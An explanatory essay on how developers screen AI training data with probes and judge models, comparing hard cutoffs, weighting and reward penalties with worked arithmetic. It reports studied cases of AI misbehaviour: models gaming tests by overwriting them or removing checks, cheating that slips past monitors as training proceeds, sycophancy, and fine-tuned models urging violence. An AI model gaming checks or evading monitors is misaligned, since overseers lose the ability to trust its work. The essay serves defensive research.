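# Hard Cutoffs and Soft Weights in Screening AI Training Data

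## What a screening score is and how it can be wrong

Developers of AI language models screen their training data with automatic classifiers. A classifier gives each example a score for how likely it is to show a trait the developer doesn't want the model to learn, such as deception, flattery or cheating. Some bad examples score low and some good ones score high, so the developer still has to decide how to use the scores. The simplest policy is a hard cutoff, which discards every example that scores above a chosen number. A soft weight keeps every example but gives it less influence on training the higher it scores. Other policies add human reviewers or use the bad examples to teach the model what to avoid. The choice depends largely on what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes.

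### The data and what they teach

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data a model has trained on, divides post-training into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are prompts with well-made responses. Preference optimisation uses preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected) and makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the kinds that earn high rewards more frequent.

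*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models with public training data, describes a recipe that uses all three. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of settings for preference training, counts 2,152,112 demonstrations and about 260,000 preference pairs in one version of the Olmo data, too many to screen by hand. Rollouts don't exist until training starts, so the classifier has to score them as the model produces them.

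A flawed training example can teach a model more than the flaw it contains. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every response contained a security hole and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, recommending violence or declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on security, even though the code was the same. Betley and colleagues concluded that the model responds to the apparent intent of the assistant in the examples as well as to their content.

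*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each demonstration is evidence about the Assistant's character, so a sly one can have more influence than its subject matter would suggest. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives more direct support. It found a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before any fine-tuning and were used when the model was fine-tuned on any of four unrelated kinds of flawed data. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment.

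Betley and colleagues trained on a dataset made up entirely of flawed examples, whereas a screened dataset would contain only the few that screening missed. Experiments that dilute the flawed data tend to find weaker effects. Still, the result gives developers a reason to care about examples that would otherwise look like ordinary noise.

It also matters which data the developer screens. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, has a reputation as a product of preference training, because people like agreeable answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open model families on three benchmarks after each stage of training. With demonstrations alone, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they showed after preference training. A developer who screens only the preference pairs would arrive late.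 (Screening demonstrations is no complete cure either: before any post-training, the same models scored between 41% and 78%.)

### From an example to a score

Most screening scores come from one of two kinds of classifier. The first, a probe, is a small model that takes as input a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a text. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained probes on labelled examples of deception, sycophancy and hallucination. Their probe takes in a whole response and returns a number between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues used a simpler method. They took prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks a two-option question, then compared the activations for the answer that agrees with the user and the answer that doesn't. The two texts differ by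 only one letter, so the difference in activations gives a rough direction for sycophancy, and any training example can be scored by how far it points in that direction. Yang and colleagues caution that a high score suggests, but does not prove, that an example strengthens sycophancy.

The other kind of scorer is a language model acting as a judge. Wong and colleagues gave their judge a description of the task, a list of ways to game an evaluation, and a scale from 0 (a genuine attempt) to 10 (an attempt aimed entirely at fooling the evaluator), and asked for a single whole number. The prompt did not mention the specific loophole that the model being trained could exploit, because a developer usually wouldn't know it in advance.

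Either way, the result is a screening score, which is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An example is flawed if it truly shows the unwanted trait and clean if it does not. The classifier flags every example that scores above the cutoff. An unflagged flawed example is a missed example (a false negative), and a flagged clean example is a false alarm (a false positive). Recall is the share of flawed examples that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are flawed.

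Lowering the cutoff raises recall but also produces more false alarms, and for subtle traits the tradeoff can be very poor. One of the settings Wong and colleagues built was a medical chat in which patients suggest their own diagnosis, which is wrong half the time, and the model can earn partial reward by going along with it. The judge caught 14% of the sycophantic replies and flagged 3% of the clean ones. The sycophancy probe caught 18% and flagged 10% of the clean replies. With a lower cutoff, it caught 75% but flagged 48% of the clean replies. That probe had been trained on examples from other settings. A second probe, trained on replies from the medical chat itself, reached 88% recall with 76% precision, so much of the problem came from the mismatch between the first probe's training examples and the data it had to screen.

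Precision also depends on how common the flaw is, so a figure from a test set rich in flaws is close to useless for planning. The reported figures imply that nearly four in ten of the medical test replies were sycophantic, which put the judge's precision a little above 70%. If the same judge, with the same 14% and 3% rates, screened a dataset in which only 2% of examples were flawed, its precision would drop to about 8%.

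### Scores as probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 40% of the examples it scores at 0.4 are flawed. Raw scores are rarely calibrated. The lower cutoff for Wong and colleagues' sycophancy probe was 0.93, but their figures imply that only about half of the replies above it were sycophantic. Scores from their main judge also meant different things on different tasks. Holding false alarms to 3 or 4% required a cutoff of 3 out of 10 for code and 7 out of 10 for medical chat.

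A hard cutoff can work even when the scores aren't accurate probabilities, because it only needs flawed examples to rank above clean ones. But weighting each example by its probability of being clean requires that probability to be accurate. The usual fix is to label a sample by hand, check how often each score is correct, and adjust the scores to match. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges are overconfident, and tests whether an adjustment that works on one task carries over to another. An adjustment that doesn't carry over is a problem even when nothing is being optimized against the judge. For example, a developer who calibrates a judge on customer-service dialogues and then uses it to screen coding rollouts has not calibrated it for coding.

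### Random, patterned and growing errors

Two classifiers with the same recall and precision can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which examples they get wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, write the chance of an error as

$$T_{ij}(x) = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i,\, x),$$

where $x$ is the text, $y$ its true class and $\tilde{y}$ the label it receives. If $T$ is the same for every text, errors are random: a flawed example has a fixed chance of slipping through, whatever it contains. The missed examples are then a thinned-out sample of all the flaws in the data.

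Errors are patterned when $T$ changes with $x$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "instance-dependent misclassification" for judges whose error rates vary with the input or its difficulty. A judge might catch crude flattery but miss flattery mixed with medical reassurance. The missed examples then resemble one another, so the model learns a consistent behavior from them. Wong and colleagues directly compared random errors with those of a real probe and judge, in a coding task where the model could cheat by overwriting its tests. They built artificial classifiers by flipping correct labels at random until 90% or 70% were right. These suppressed cheating at least as well as the real probe and judge, although the real ones were no less accurate in tests before training.

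Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that when a judge rates a model before and after a change, any constant bias cancels in the comparison, unless the change falls wholly within the judge's blind spot. Screening keeps or removes each example based on its own score, with no such comparison, so the bias doesn't cancel and examples with flaws the judge can't detect end up in the training set.

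Errors can also grow because the model trains against the classifier. Demonstrations are fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the examples. If flagged rollouts earn less reward, training favours cheating that the classifier misses, so recall measured at the start of a run may not hold by the end. In one setting of Wong and colleagues, a probe had 68% recall before training but caught only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during it. A classifier's error profile is how often it errs in each direction and which of these kinds of error it makes.

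### What audits of safety datasets have found

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and its developer measures recall and precision against labelled examples, so labelling mistakes affect both the training and the measurements. Public audits of labels deal mostly with harmful content, and we can only guess whether the error rates they report apply to labels about character. I suspect the rates are higher for character, since deceit is often harder to recognise than a slur, but no audit here settles it.

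Zhu and colleagues checked 11 datasets that developers use to make models harmless. Their algorithm compares each text's label with the labels of the most similar texts and flags those that don't match. It found errors in 6.16% of labels on average, from about 2% in the cleanest dataset to 15% in the noisiest, although people did not verify every case. The 15% figure, for a set of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, is partly an artefact of how Zhu and colleagues converted the labels. The original labels recorded which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation harmless and the other harmful, even where both were harmful. With the pairs left whole, the figure fell to 5.4%.

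Other audits of Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") data give much larger numbers. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model (a model that predicts which response people prefer) on the human labels, and its predictions differed from 25% of them. Those labels weren't necessarily wrong, but training with them flipped gave better results than training on the originals, so a fair number of the flips were probably right. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the conversations that annotators had preferred as harmless. They judged 11.8% acceptable. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model wrote gibberish or repeated the question instead of answering, and 43.7% were harmful but were preferred because the alternative was worse.

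Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language-model judge to label responses in two preference datasets as safe or unsafe. The judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH as safe and 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. The judge makes errors, but they are unlikely to explain numbers this large. Annotators had been asked which response was better, and later users took their answers to mean that a response was good or bad, so the mismatch is mostly not due to careless annotation. This is a clear example of patterned error. A classifier that learned from "chosen" as a stand-in for "clean" would reliably pass milder harmful replies.

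Sometimes there is no clear correct label. *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that annotators of BeaverTails, another safety dataset, agreed on whether an exchange was safe only 81.68% of the time. Fine distinctions are harder to label reliably than coarse ones. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of records of AI agents at work, five reviewers went through every record after automatic filtering. They changed 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe, but corrected 165 labels for the source of the risk, the type of failure or the harm, across 129 records. Screening for character depends on fine distinctions, such as whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake.

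### A dataset of 100,000 examples

We can compare policies on equal terms using an invented dataset of 100,000 examples, which a perfectly calibrated classifier has sorted into four score groups.

| Score | Examples | Flawed | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90,000 | 90 | 89,910 |
| 0.05 | 7,000 | 350 | 6,650 |
| 0.40 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | 760 | 240 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 |

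Each clean example kept adds 1 point to the dataset's value, each flawed one kept subtracts 10, and discarded examples count for nothing. Without screening, the dataset is worth 98,000 − (10 × 2,000) = 78,000 points. A perfect classifier would raise that to 98,000, so screening can add at most 20,000 points. The penalty of 10 is arbitrary, and it assumes that the thousandth flawed example does as much harm as the first, which may well not hold in real training.

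A cutoff at 0.3 flags the top two groups, a total of 3,000 examples. Of these, 1,560 are flawed, so recall is 1,560 / 2,000 = 78% and precision is 1,560 / 3,000 = 52%. The classifier misses 440 flawed examples and wrongly flags 1,440 clean ones. It makes both kinds of error even though its scores are calibrated. A score of 0.40 can be exactly right as a probability for a group of 1,200 clean examples and 800 flawed ones, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

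As a classifier's error increases, the model can learn more flawed material and training can lose more useful material. A policy shows graceful degradation if both effects grow slowly and smoothly, so that a classifier slightly worse than expected produces a model slightly worse than expected. In the bad case, the model seems fine over a range of error rates and then suddenly acquires the unwanted trait. The number of missed examples is only a rough measure of how much the model learns from flawed material, because 440 unrelated lapses may teach it less than 440 instances of the same trick.

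Developers have five main ways to act on the scores. Discarding removes every example that scores above a cutoff. Negative labeling trains the model away from flagged examples, for instance through a penalty or by using them as the rejected side of a preference pair. Probability weighting multiplies each example's contribution to training by a number that falls as its score rises. Tiered handling keeps low-scoring examples, discards high-scoring ones and sends those in the middle for a further check, often by people. A noise-robust objective changes the training loss to account for some of the labels being wrong.

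## Discarding everything above a cutoff

A discarded example can't teach the model anything, good or bad. Discarding needs no change to the training method, and developers can list exactly what they removed. If a dataset's value is the sum of its examples' values, no scheme of partial weights can beat a hard cutoff, even though a hard cutoff counts an example just under the cutoff in full and ignores a near-identical one just above it. Hard cutoffs have also worked well for keeping hazardous knowledge out of pretrained models.

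### Placing the cutoff

The cutoff follows from a standard result in decision theory. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out how to act on a probability when the two possible mistakes have different costs. The best action has the lowest expected cost, which can mean acting as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large credit-card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

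For training data, let $p$ be the probability that an example is flawed, $v$ the value of keeping a clean example and $h$ the harm of keeping a flawed one. Discarding an example is worth 0. Keeping it is worth, on average,

$$(1-p)\,v - p\,h,$$

which is positive when

$$p < \frac{v}{v+h}.$$

In the invented dataset of 100,000 examples, $v$ is 1 and $h$ is 10, so the cutoff is 1/11, or about 0.09. A developer who accepts those values should discard an example that is 90% likely to be clean.

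Only the ratio of $h$ to $v$ matters, which helps because the harm of one dishonest demonstration is hard to quantify. A rough guess may be enough. The invented dataset has no scores between 0.05 and 0.40, so any harm between 1.5 and 19 leads to the same decisions as a harm of 10.

Elkan also recommends measuring all benefits from one fixed baseline. A public dataset of German loan applicants comes with a table of costs: 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for any correct decision. But a refused applicant brings the bank the same income whether or not they would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The faulty table still gives the right cutoff, but it gives wrong comparisons between different groups of customers. In Elkan's example, it shows a difference of 6 where the bank's accounts would show 8. A developer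 could make the same mistake with training data by comparing two screened datasets only by the total penalty for their screening mistakes, and so prefer the one with far fewer useful examples.

The formula also needs calibrated scores. For scores that rank examples correctly but are too extreme, Elkan suggests finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. Scores also need correcting when flaws are rarer in the data than they were in the classifier's own training set. Suppose a classifier learned from a set in which half the examples were flawed, and now screens data in which 2% are. If flawed examples look alike in both places, and so do clean ones, a theorem of Elkan's implies that

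$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98},$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score. A true probability of 1/11 then corresponds to a score of about 0.83. A developer who applied the cutoff of 0.09 directly to the scores would throw out examples with a 0.2% chance of being flawed.

Even a corrected cutoff may not be the best one in practice. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides, also uses the German loan data and shows that the cutoff that performed best for one classifier was far from the theoretical one. The slides recommend trying several cutoffs on held-out data and, if two do equally well, choosing the one for which nearby cutoffs also do well.

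### Why partial weights don't help

A softer policy would give each example $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. If the values of examples add up, the dataset is worth

$$V = \sum_i w_i \left[(1-p_i)\,v - p_i\,h\right].$$

The term in brackets doesn't depend on any of the weights, so $V$ is linear in each of them. The best $w_i$ is 1 if the term is positive, since every increase in $w_i$ then adds value, and 0 if it is negative. A weight in between can never do better than both 0 and 1.

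The invented dataset shows how much is at stake in each score group.

| Score | Examples | Average value of keeping one | Value of keeping the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90,000 | 0.989 | 89,010 |
| 0.05 | 7,000 | 0.45 | 3,150 |
| 0.40 | 2,000 | −3.40 | −6,800 |
| 0.76 | 1,000 | −7.36 | −7,360 |

A cutoff of 1/11 keeps the top two groups, for a total of 92,160 points. It flags the same examples as the earlier cutoff of 0.3, so it also keeps 440 flawed examples and loses 1,440 clean ones, but it still gains 14,160 of the 20,000 points that perfect screening would add. Although most examples in the 0.40 group are clean, giving the group half weight would lower the total by 3,400 points. A cutoff of 0.5, which discards only examples more likely to be flawed than clean, would keep the whole group and lower the total to 85,360.

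All of this assumes that the total value is the sum of the examples' individual values. If returns diminish, so that the thousandth example of a kind adds less than the first, the total is no longer linear in the weights, and a partial weight can be the best choice.

### Small errors in the cutoff

A hard rule doesn't need a very precise cutoff, because the examples next to the best cutoff matter least. At exactly $p = v/(v+h)$, keeping an example and discarding it are worth the same. If the cutoff is off by a small amount $\delta$, each mistake loses at most $\delta(v+h)$, and the number of mistakes is roughly proportional to $\delta$. The total loss therefore grows with the square of the error.

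Suppose the invented dataset had another 1,000 examples, with scores spread evenly from 0.09 to 0.19. A developer who set the cutoff at 0.19 would keep them all and lose about 550 points, or 0.6% of the total. With a cutoff of 0.14, the loss would be about 140 points.

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, measured this in a simulation. They studied models that learn from pairs, such as images and captions, when many of the pairs are mismatched. Their method trains a model on half of the data, uses it to score the pairs in the other half, and trains a new model on the pairs that score above a cutoff. With 10,000 artificial pairs, 30% of them correctly matched, the error varied with the share of pairs kept, as follows.

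| Share retained | Mean error (× 10⁻⁴) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.76 | 4.00 |
| 10% | 11.79 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 9.85 | 1.39 |
| 30% | 9.08 | 1.15 |
| 40% | 8.97 | 1.09 |
| 50% | 8.71 | 1.05 |
| 100% | 16.51 | 2.03 |

The error was lowest when half the pairs were kept, although only 30% were correctly matched, because some mismatched pairs happen to fit together well enough to be useful. Differences in error between keeping 30% and keeping 50% were well within the noise. Keeping everything nearly doubled the error, and keeping only the top 1% more than tripled it. These results should be applied to character with caution, because Pareek and colleagues assumed that mismatches occur at random, and a random mismatch is closer to useless than harmful. If flawed examples consistently taught something bad, the range of cutoffs with similar error could be narrower.

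Experiments on language models also find a range of reasonable cutoffs, but keeping too little or too much data can produce a worse model. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) trained billion-parameter models on the top 10%, 15% or 20% of web documents in Chinese, German and French. Keeping 10% was competitive, though one version of the classifier did better when more was kept. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that models trained on the best half of a dataset beat those trained on 25% or 82% of it.

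The best cutoff can also change as models grow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best share of documents to keep rose from 3% to 30% as training compute grew a thousandfold. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the unfiltered collection beat every filtered version when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. These experiments removed low-quality text, for which $h$ is close to zero, and a large model can apparently learn something useful even from that text. A developer who screens for deception shouldn't assume that larger models call for looser cutoffs, because these results are no evidence that a deceptive example becomes harmless at scale.

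### Filtering biothreat knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of discarding data at scale in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. For safety, they tested the models' knowledge with questions on related but less dangerous topics.

Their filter has two stages. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these topics, which yielded a blocklist of 6,178 terms after further checks. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two blocked terms and go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small classifier, which scores each document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk's score exceeds the cutoff. The most compute-intensive version of this process added 0.83% to the computation used for training.

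O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much. On expert-labelled test documents and rewritten versions of them, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the test included web documents, but these were unusually hard cases because they had already triggered the blocklist. The strictest setup removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the final phase reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

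O'Brien and colleagues chose a classifier cutoff of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the final-phase data. They didn't derive it by weighing harms against benefits, but if the classifier's scores were true probabilities, this cutoff would mean that a missed document does about 94 times as much harm as a clean one does good. Another of their models used a cutoff of 0.5 in both phases, which removed 2.02% of the final-phase documents and 0.94% of the main-phase documents.

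Filtering lowered scores on the hazardous topics and left general scores about the same. On multiple-choice questions about those topics (where guessing would score 25%), the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and four filtered models scored between 34.0% and 36.8%. In a harder format that doesn't show the model the answer options together, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered ones scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, about the same as guessing. Average scores on general tests were 56.1% without filtering and between 55.5% and 57.9% with it. The four filtered models combined the strict and two-stage filters in different ways, but their average scores on the hazardous topics were within about one percentage point of each other. This agrees with the arithmetic, which shows that a filter's exact strictness matters less once its cutoff is roughly right.

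The many false alarms did so little damage partly because the lost text was replaceable. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one, and in the final phase O'Brien and colleagues filled gaps with scientific documents that the classifier had approved. When a developer can easily replace an example, losing it does little harm, so $v$ is small and the best cutoff is low. Many post-training examples are replaceable too, especially rollouts, which the model can produce again using some extra compute.

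The filtered models also resisted learning hazardous information during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biothreat-related text. That is more than ten times what earlier defences applied after pretraining could withstand. This is a strong argument for discarding hazardous data rather than teaching a model to suppress what it has learned. However, the filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone put in the prompt.

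### Wrong labels and high-recall cutoffs

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, examined the effect of using a less accurate filter. They tried to remove medical knowledge from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. Most of their filters removed individual medical tokens from the training signal and kept the rest of the document.

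Discarding individual tokens worked much better than discarding whole documents. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical, so discarding them removed as much harmless text as medical text. After filtering by token, the largest model was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. After filtering by document, an unfiltered model needed about 1/30. Developers face a similar choice in post-training when a long conversation contains one deceptive sentence, since they can discard the whole conversation or only that sentence.

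To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford flipped its labels at random. The original labels already disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time. If $a = 0.89$ is the original accuracy and $r$ the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a).$$

Flipping a tenth of the labels raises the error rate to about 19%. In a series of models of up to 521 million parameters trained at each noise level, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the classifier was good, but further errors made little difference once it was already bad.

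A likely reason is that the model learns the most from the first medical passages the filter misses. Raising the share missed from 1% to 2% doubles the medical text in the training set, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% barely changes the amount. Whatever the cause, the filter did not degrade gracefully, even though its errors were random, the kind that are supposed to be mild. Random errors did far less damage in Wong and colleagues' coding task, where training penalised flagged cheating. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a penalty only has to make cheating less rewarding on average than not cheating, whereas a filter has no effect on the examples it misses.

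With a poor classifier, Rathi and Radford recommend lowering the cutoff until recall is very high and accepting the false positives. This removes nearly all of the medical text and much, but not all, of the other text. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In their experiments, filtering out more tokens brought larger models closer to the ideal of doing badly on medicine and well on everything else. But it also made models of any given size worse across the board, so a developer who follows this advice needs a bigger model or more training to make up the loss.

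In the invented dataset, lowering the cutoff from 1/11 to 0.01 discards the 0.05 group as well. Recall rises from 78% to 95.5%, and the number of flawed examples that remain falls from 440 to 90. But the number of clean examples lost rises from 1,440 to 8,090, precision falls to 19%, and the total drops by 3,150 points to 89,010. The lower cutoff would be better only if a flawed example did more than 19 times as much harm as a clean one does good. The harm could be that high if the first few missed examples are the most damaging.

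### From knowledge to character

Both studies removed knowledge from pretraining data, and there is good reason to doubt that all their results apply to character in post-training. A fact about a virus appears in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents can't easily work out the fact. But a model can flatter or mislead a user without specialised knowledge, and ordinary text is full of people doing both.

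O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can build strong safeguards against precise knowledge but not against propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained, one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to make harmful through fine-tuning, and it was much easier to make harmful with a few bad examples in the prompt. Techniques that intervene in the model's activations after pretraining worked better. The models were small, and the test measured compliance with harmful requests, which is related to character but not the same thing.

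Rathi and Radford are more optimistic and expect their results to extend to filtering for character and for misalignment, though they didn't test this. But they found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, and post-training comes later still, when a model has already read about every kind of dishonesty. They also say that very capable models might learn an unwanted ability from the few samples the filter misses, which could reduce the benefits of filtering at the largest scales.

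Developers who filter post-training data have a more modest goal, however. When they remove deceptive demonstrations, they want to avoid teaching the model that its assistant character deceives people. Discarding can help with that even if the model still knows what deception is and can still lie. The cutoff formula still applies, since it needs only a probability and two values. But the resistance to later fine-tuning and the near-chance test scores may not carry over, because both came from models that had never learned the material.

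### Losing a whole kind of data

The effect of losing 1,440 of 98,000 clean examples depends on which ones they are, and the classifier doesn't remove them at random. If 1,200 of them were the only conversations in which the assistant writes dialogue for a fictional liar, the trained model could become noticeably worse at fiction. A sycophancy filter might remove most of the cases where the assistant agrees with the user because the user is right, and the resulting model could learn to disagree for the sake of it.

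Speech researchers routinely discard very short sounds because measurements of them are unreliable. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) varied the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds in fifteen languages. Russian was included for its extreme vowel reduction (the shortening and weakening of unstressed vowels), but the cutoff removed those reduced vowels. The damage was hard to predict. Russian lost the most data, yet the comparison between speech systems changed more in three other languages. In Polish, the cutoff shrank the gap between the systems from −0.047 to −0.002. Across languages, a measure of bias meant to predict such effects barely correlated with them. Trying several cutoffs revealed the problem, but doing so for a language model requires several training runs.

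Filters can remove part of what they are supposed to find. Many developers train a classifier to tell a small, high-quality collection from ordinary web text, then keep the highest-scoring web documents. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that such a classifier also rejects part of the high-quality collection. In that case the loss did no obvious harm, and models trained on the selected web text sometimes beat models trained on the collection. But the selected text didn't always make models better at predicting the high-quality text, so the classifier had learned something other than what its designers intended.

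The cutoff formula can account for rare kinds of data because $v$ can differ between examples. Elkan makes a similar point about card fraud, where the cost of approving a bad transaction depends on its size. If clean examples of fictional dialogue are scarce enough to be worth 10 points each, the cutoff for fictional dialogue rises from 1/11 to 1/2, and the developer should keep dialogue that scores 0.40. To set separate cutoffs, the developer has to know which kinds of data are scarce before deleting them.

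## Training against flagged examples

Instead of discarding a flagged example, the developer can give it a negative label and train the model to be less likely to produce anything like it. This can suppress habits that discarding leaves in place, but it makes false alarms more harmful, because each one trains the model away from good behaviour. A negative label therefore requires stronger evidence than a discard, and many examples have scores high enough to justify only discarding.

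### From a flag to a push

Supervised training normally minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of a demonstration. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a counterpart for tokens that the model should avoid. Their unlikelihood loss is

$$-\log(1-p),$$

which is close to zero when the token is already improbable and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

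Welleck and colleagues used the method to reduce repetition. When their model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short phrases it wrote were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They had the model write continuations, applied the loss to tokens in repeated phrases, and cut repetition substantially in under 1,500 training updates. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the loss to labelled examples of contradictory dialogue, which is closer to screening for character. The trained models contradicted themselves less.

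A cruder method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and maximises $-\log p$. The unlikelihood loss pushes down a token's raw score with a force proportional to $p$, so the force fades as the token becomes rare. Under gradient ascent the force is proportional to $1-p$, so it is strongest on tokens that the model has almost stopped producing. Neither method specifies a replacement for the unwanted token, so training on good examples has to supply one. For example, if the unlikelihood loss has the same weight as the ordinary loss and the unwanted token has a probability above one half, an update raises the probability of every other token, sensible or not.

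In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model according to the rewards it receives. In the group-relative methods that Li and Shi (2026) describe in *RLVP*, the model makes several attempts at each task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the spread of rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

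Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding problem. One solves it, one passes the tests by cheating, and two fail. Passing the tests earns 3.5 points and failing earns 0.5. The advantages, calculated without the division, depend on what the developer does with the cheating attempt.

| Treatment of the cheating attempt | Group average | Solved | Cheated | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
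| Discard | 1.5 | +2.0 | no effect | −1.0 |
| Penalty of 3 | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Penalty of 4 | 1.0 | +2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A penalty of 3 only cancels what cheating earned, so the model gets the same reward as for an honest failure. Some developers do roughly this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on software tasks in which a judge examines submissions that pass the tests and gives those that cheated a reward of zero. *MiRL* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, gives a reward only if the tests pass and a judge finds that the agent avoided a specified misbehaviour. Withholding the reward pushes the model away from cheating whenever another attempt in the group succeeds honestly. If no attempt does, all four earn 0.5, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A penalty of 4 would discourage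 cheating even then.

Training can also target individual flagged tokens instead of a whole response. Under a rule that *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes, flagged tokens get no credit when an attempt's reward is above average and extra blame when it is below average. Wrongly flagging a few tokens in a successful attempt therefore does about as much harm as discarding them.

### Making cheating unprofitable

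The main reason to penalise is that classifiers miss things. When a developer discards flagged rollouts, the missed ones still earn their full reward and push the model towards cheating, and nothing pushes it back. Better recall slows this process without reversing it. With a penalty, the attempts that the classifier catches offset the ones that it misses. If cheating earns $G$ more than the alternative, the classifier catches a share $r$ of it, and each caught attempt loses $P$, then cheating doesn't pay when

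$$rP > G.$$

A classifier that catches only half of the cheating is good enough if the penalty is more than twice the gain.

False alarms weaken the deterrent. If the classifier also flags a share $f$ of honest attempts, those lose $fP$ on average, and the condition becomes

$$(r-f)P > G.$$

A classifier that flags honest and dishonest attempts at the same rate can't deter dishonesty, however large the penalty. In the medical chat that Wong and colleagues built, agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earns 0.5 points more than being wrong in some other way. To cancel that advantage, the penalty must exceed 0.5 divided by the difference between the flag rates for sycophantic and clean replies. Their judge flagged 14% of sycophantic replies and 3% of clean ones, so it would need a penalty above about 4.5 points, on a task where the highest reward is 1. The sycophancy probe with the lower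 cutoff flagged 75% and 48%, so it would need only about 1.9 points. By this measure the probe is the better deterrent, even though it flags far more clean replies.

These figures assume that recall does not fall during training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this assumption with an arithmetic game from *Countdown-Code*, which Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed to study cheating. A model could cheat in several ways, including replacing the test with one that always passes and removing one of the test's checks. The classifier flagged every case of the first trick and none of the others. Penalties eliminated the first trick, but the model then removed the check in about 26% of its attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference, as the formula predicts when recall for the remaining trick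 is zero.

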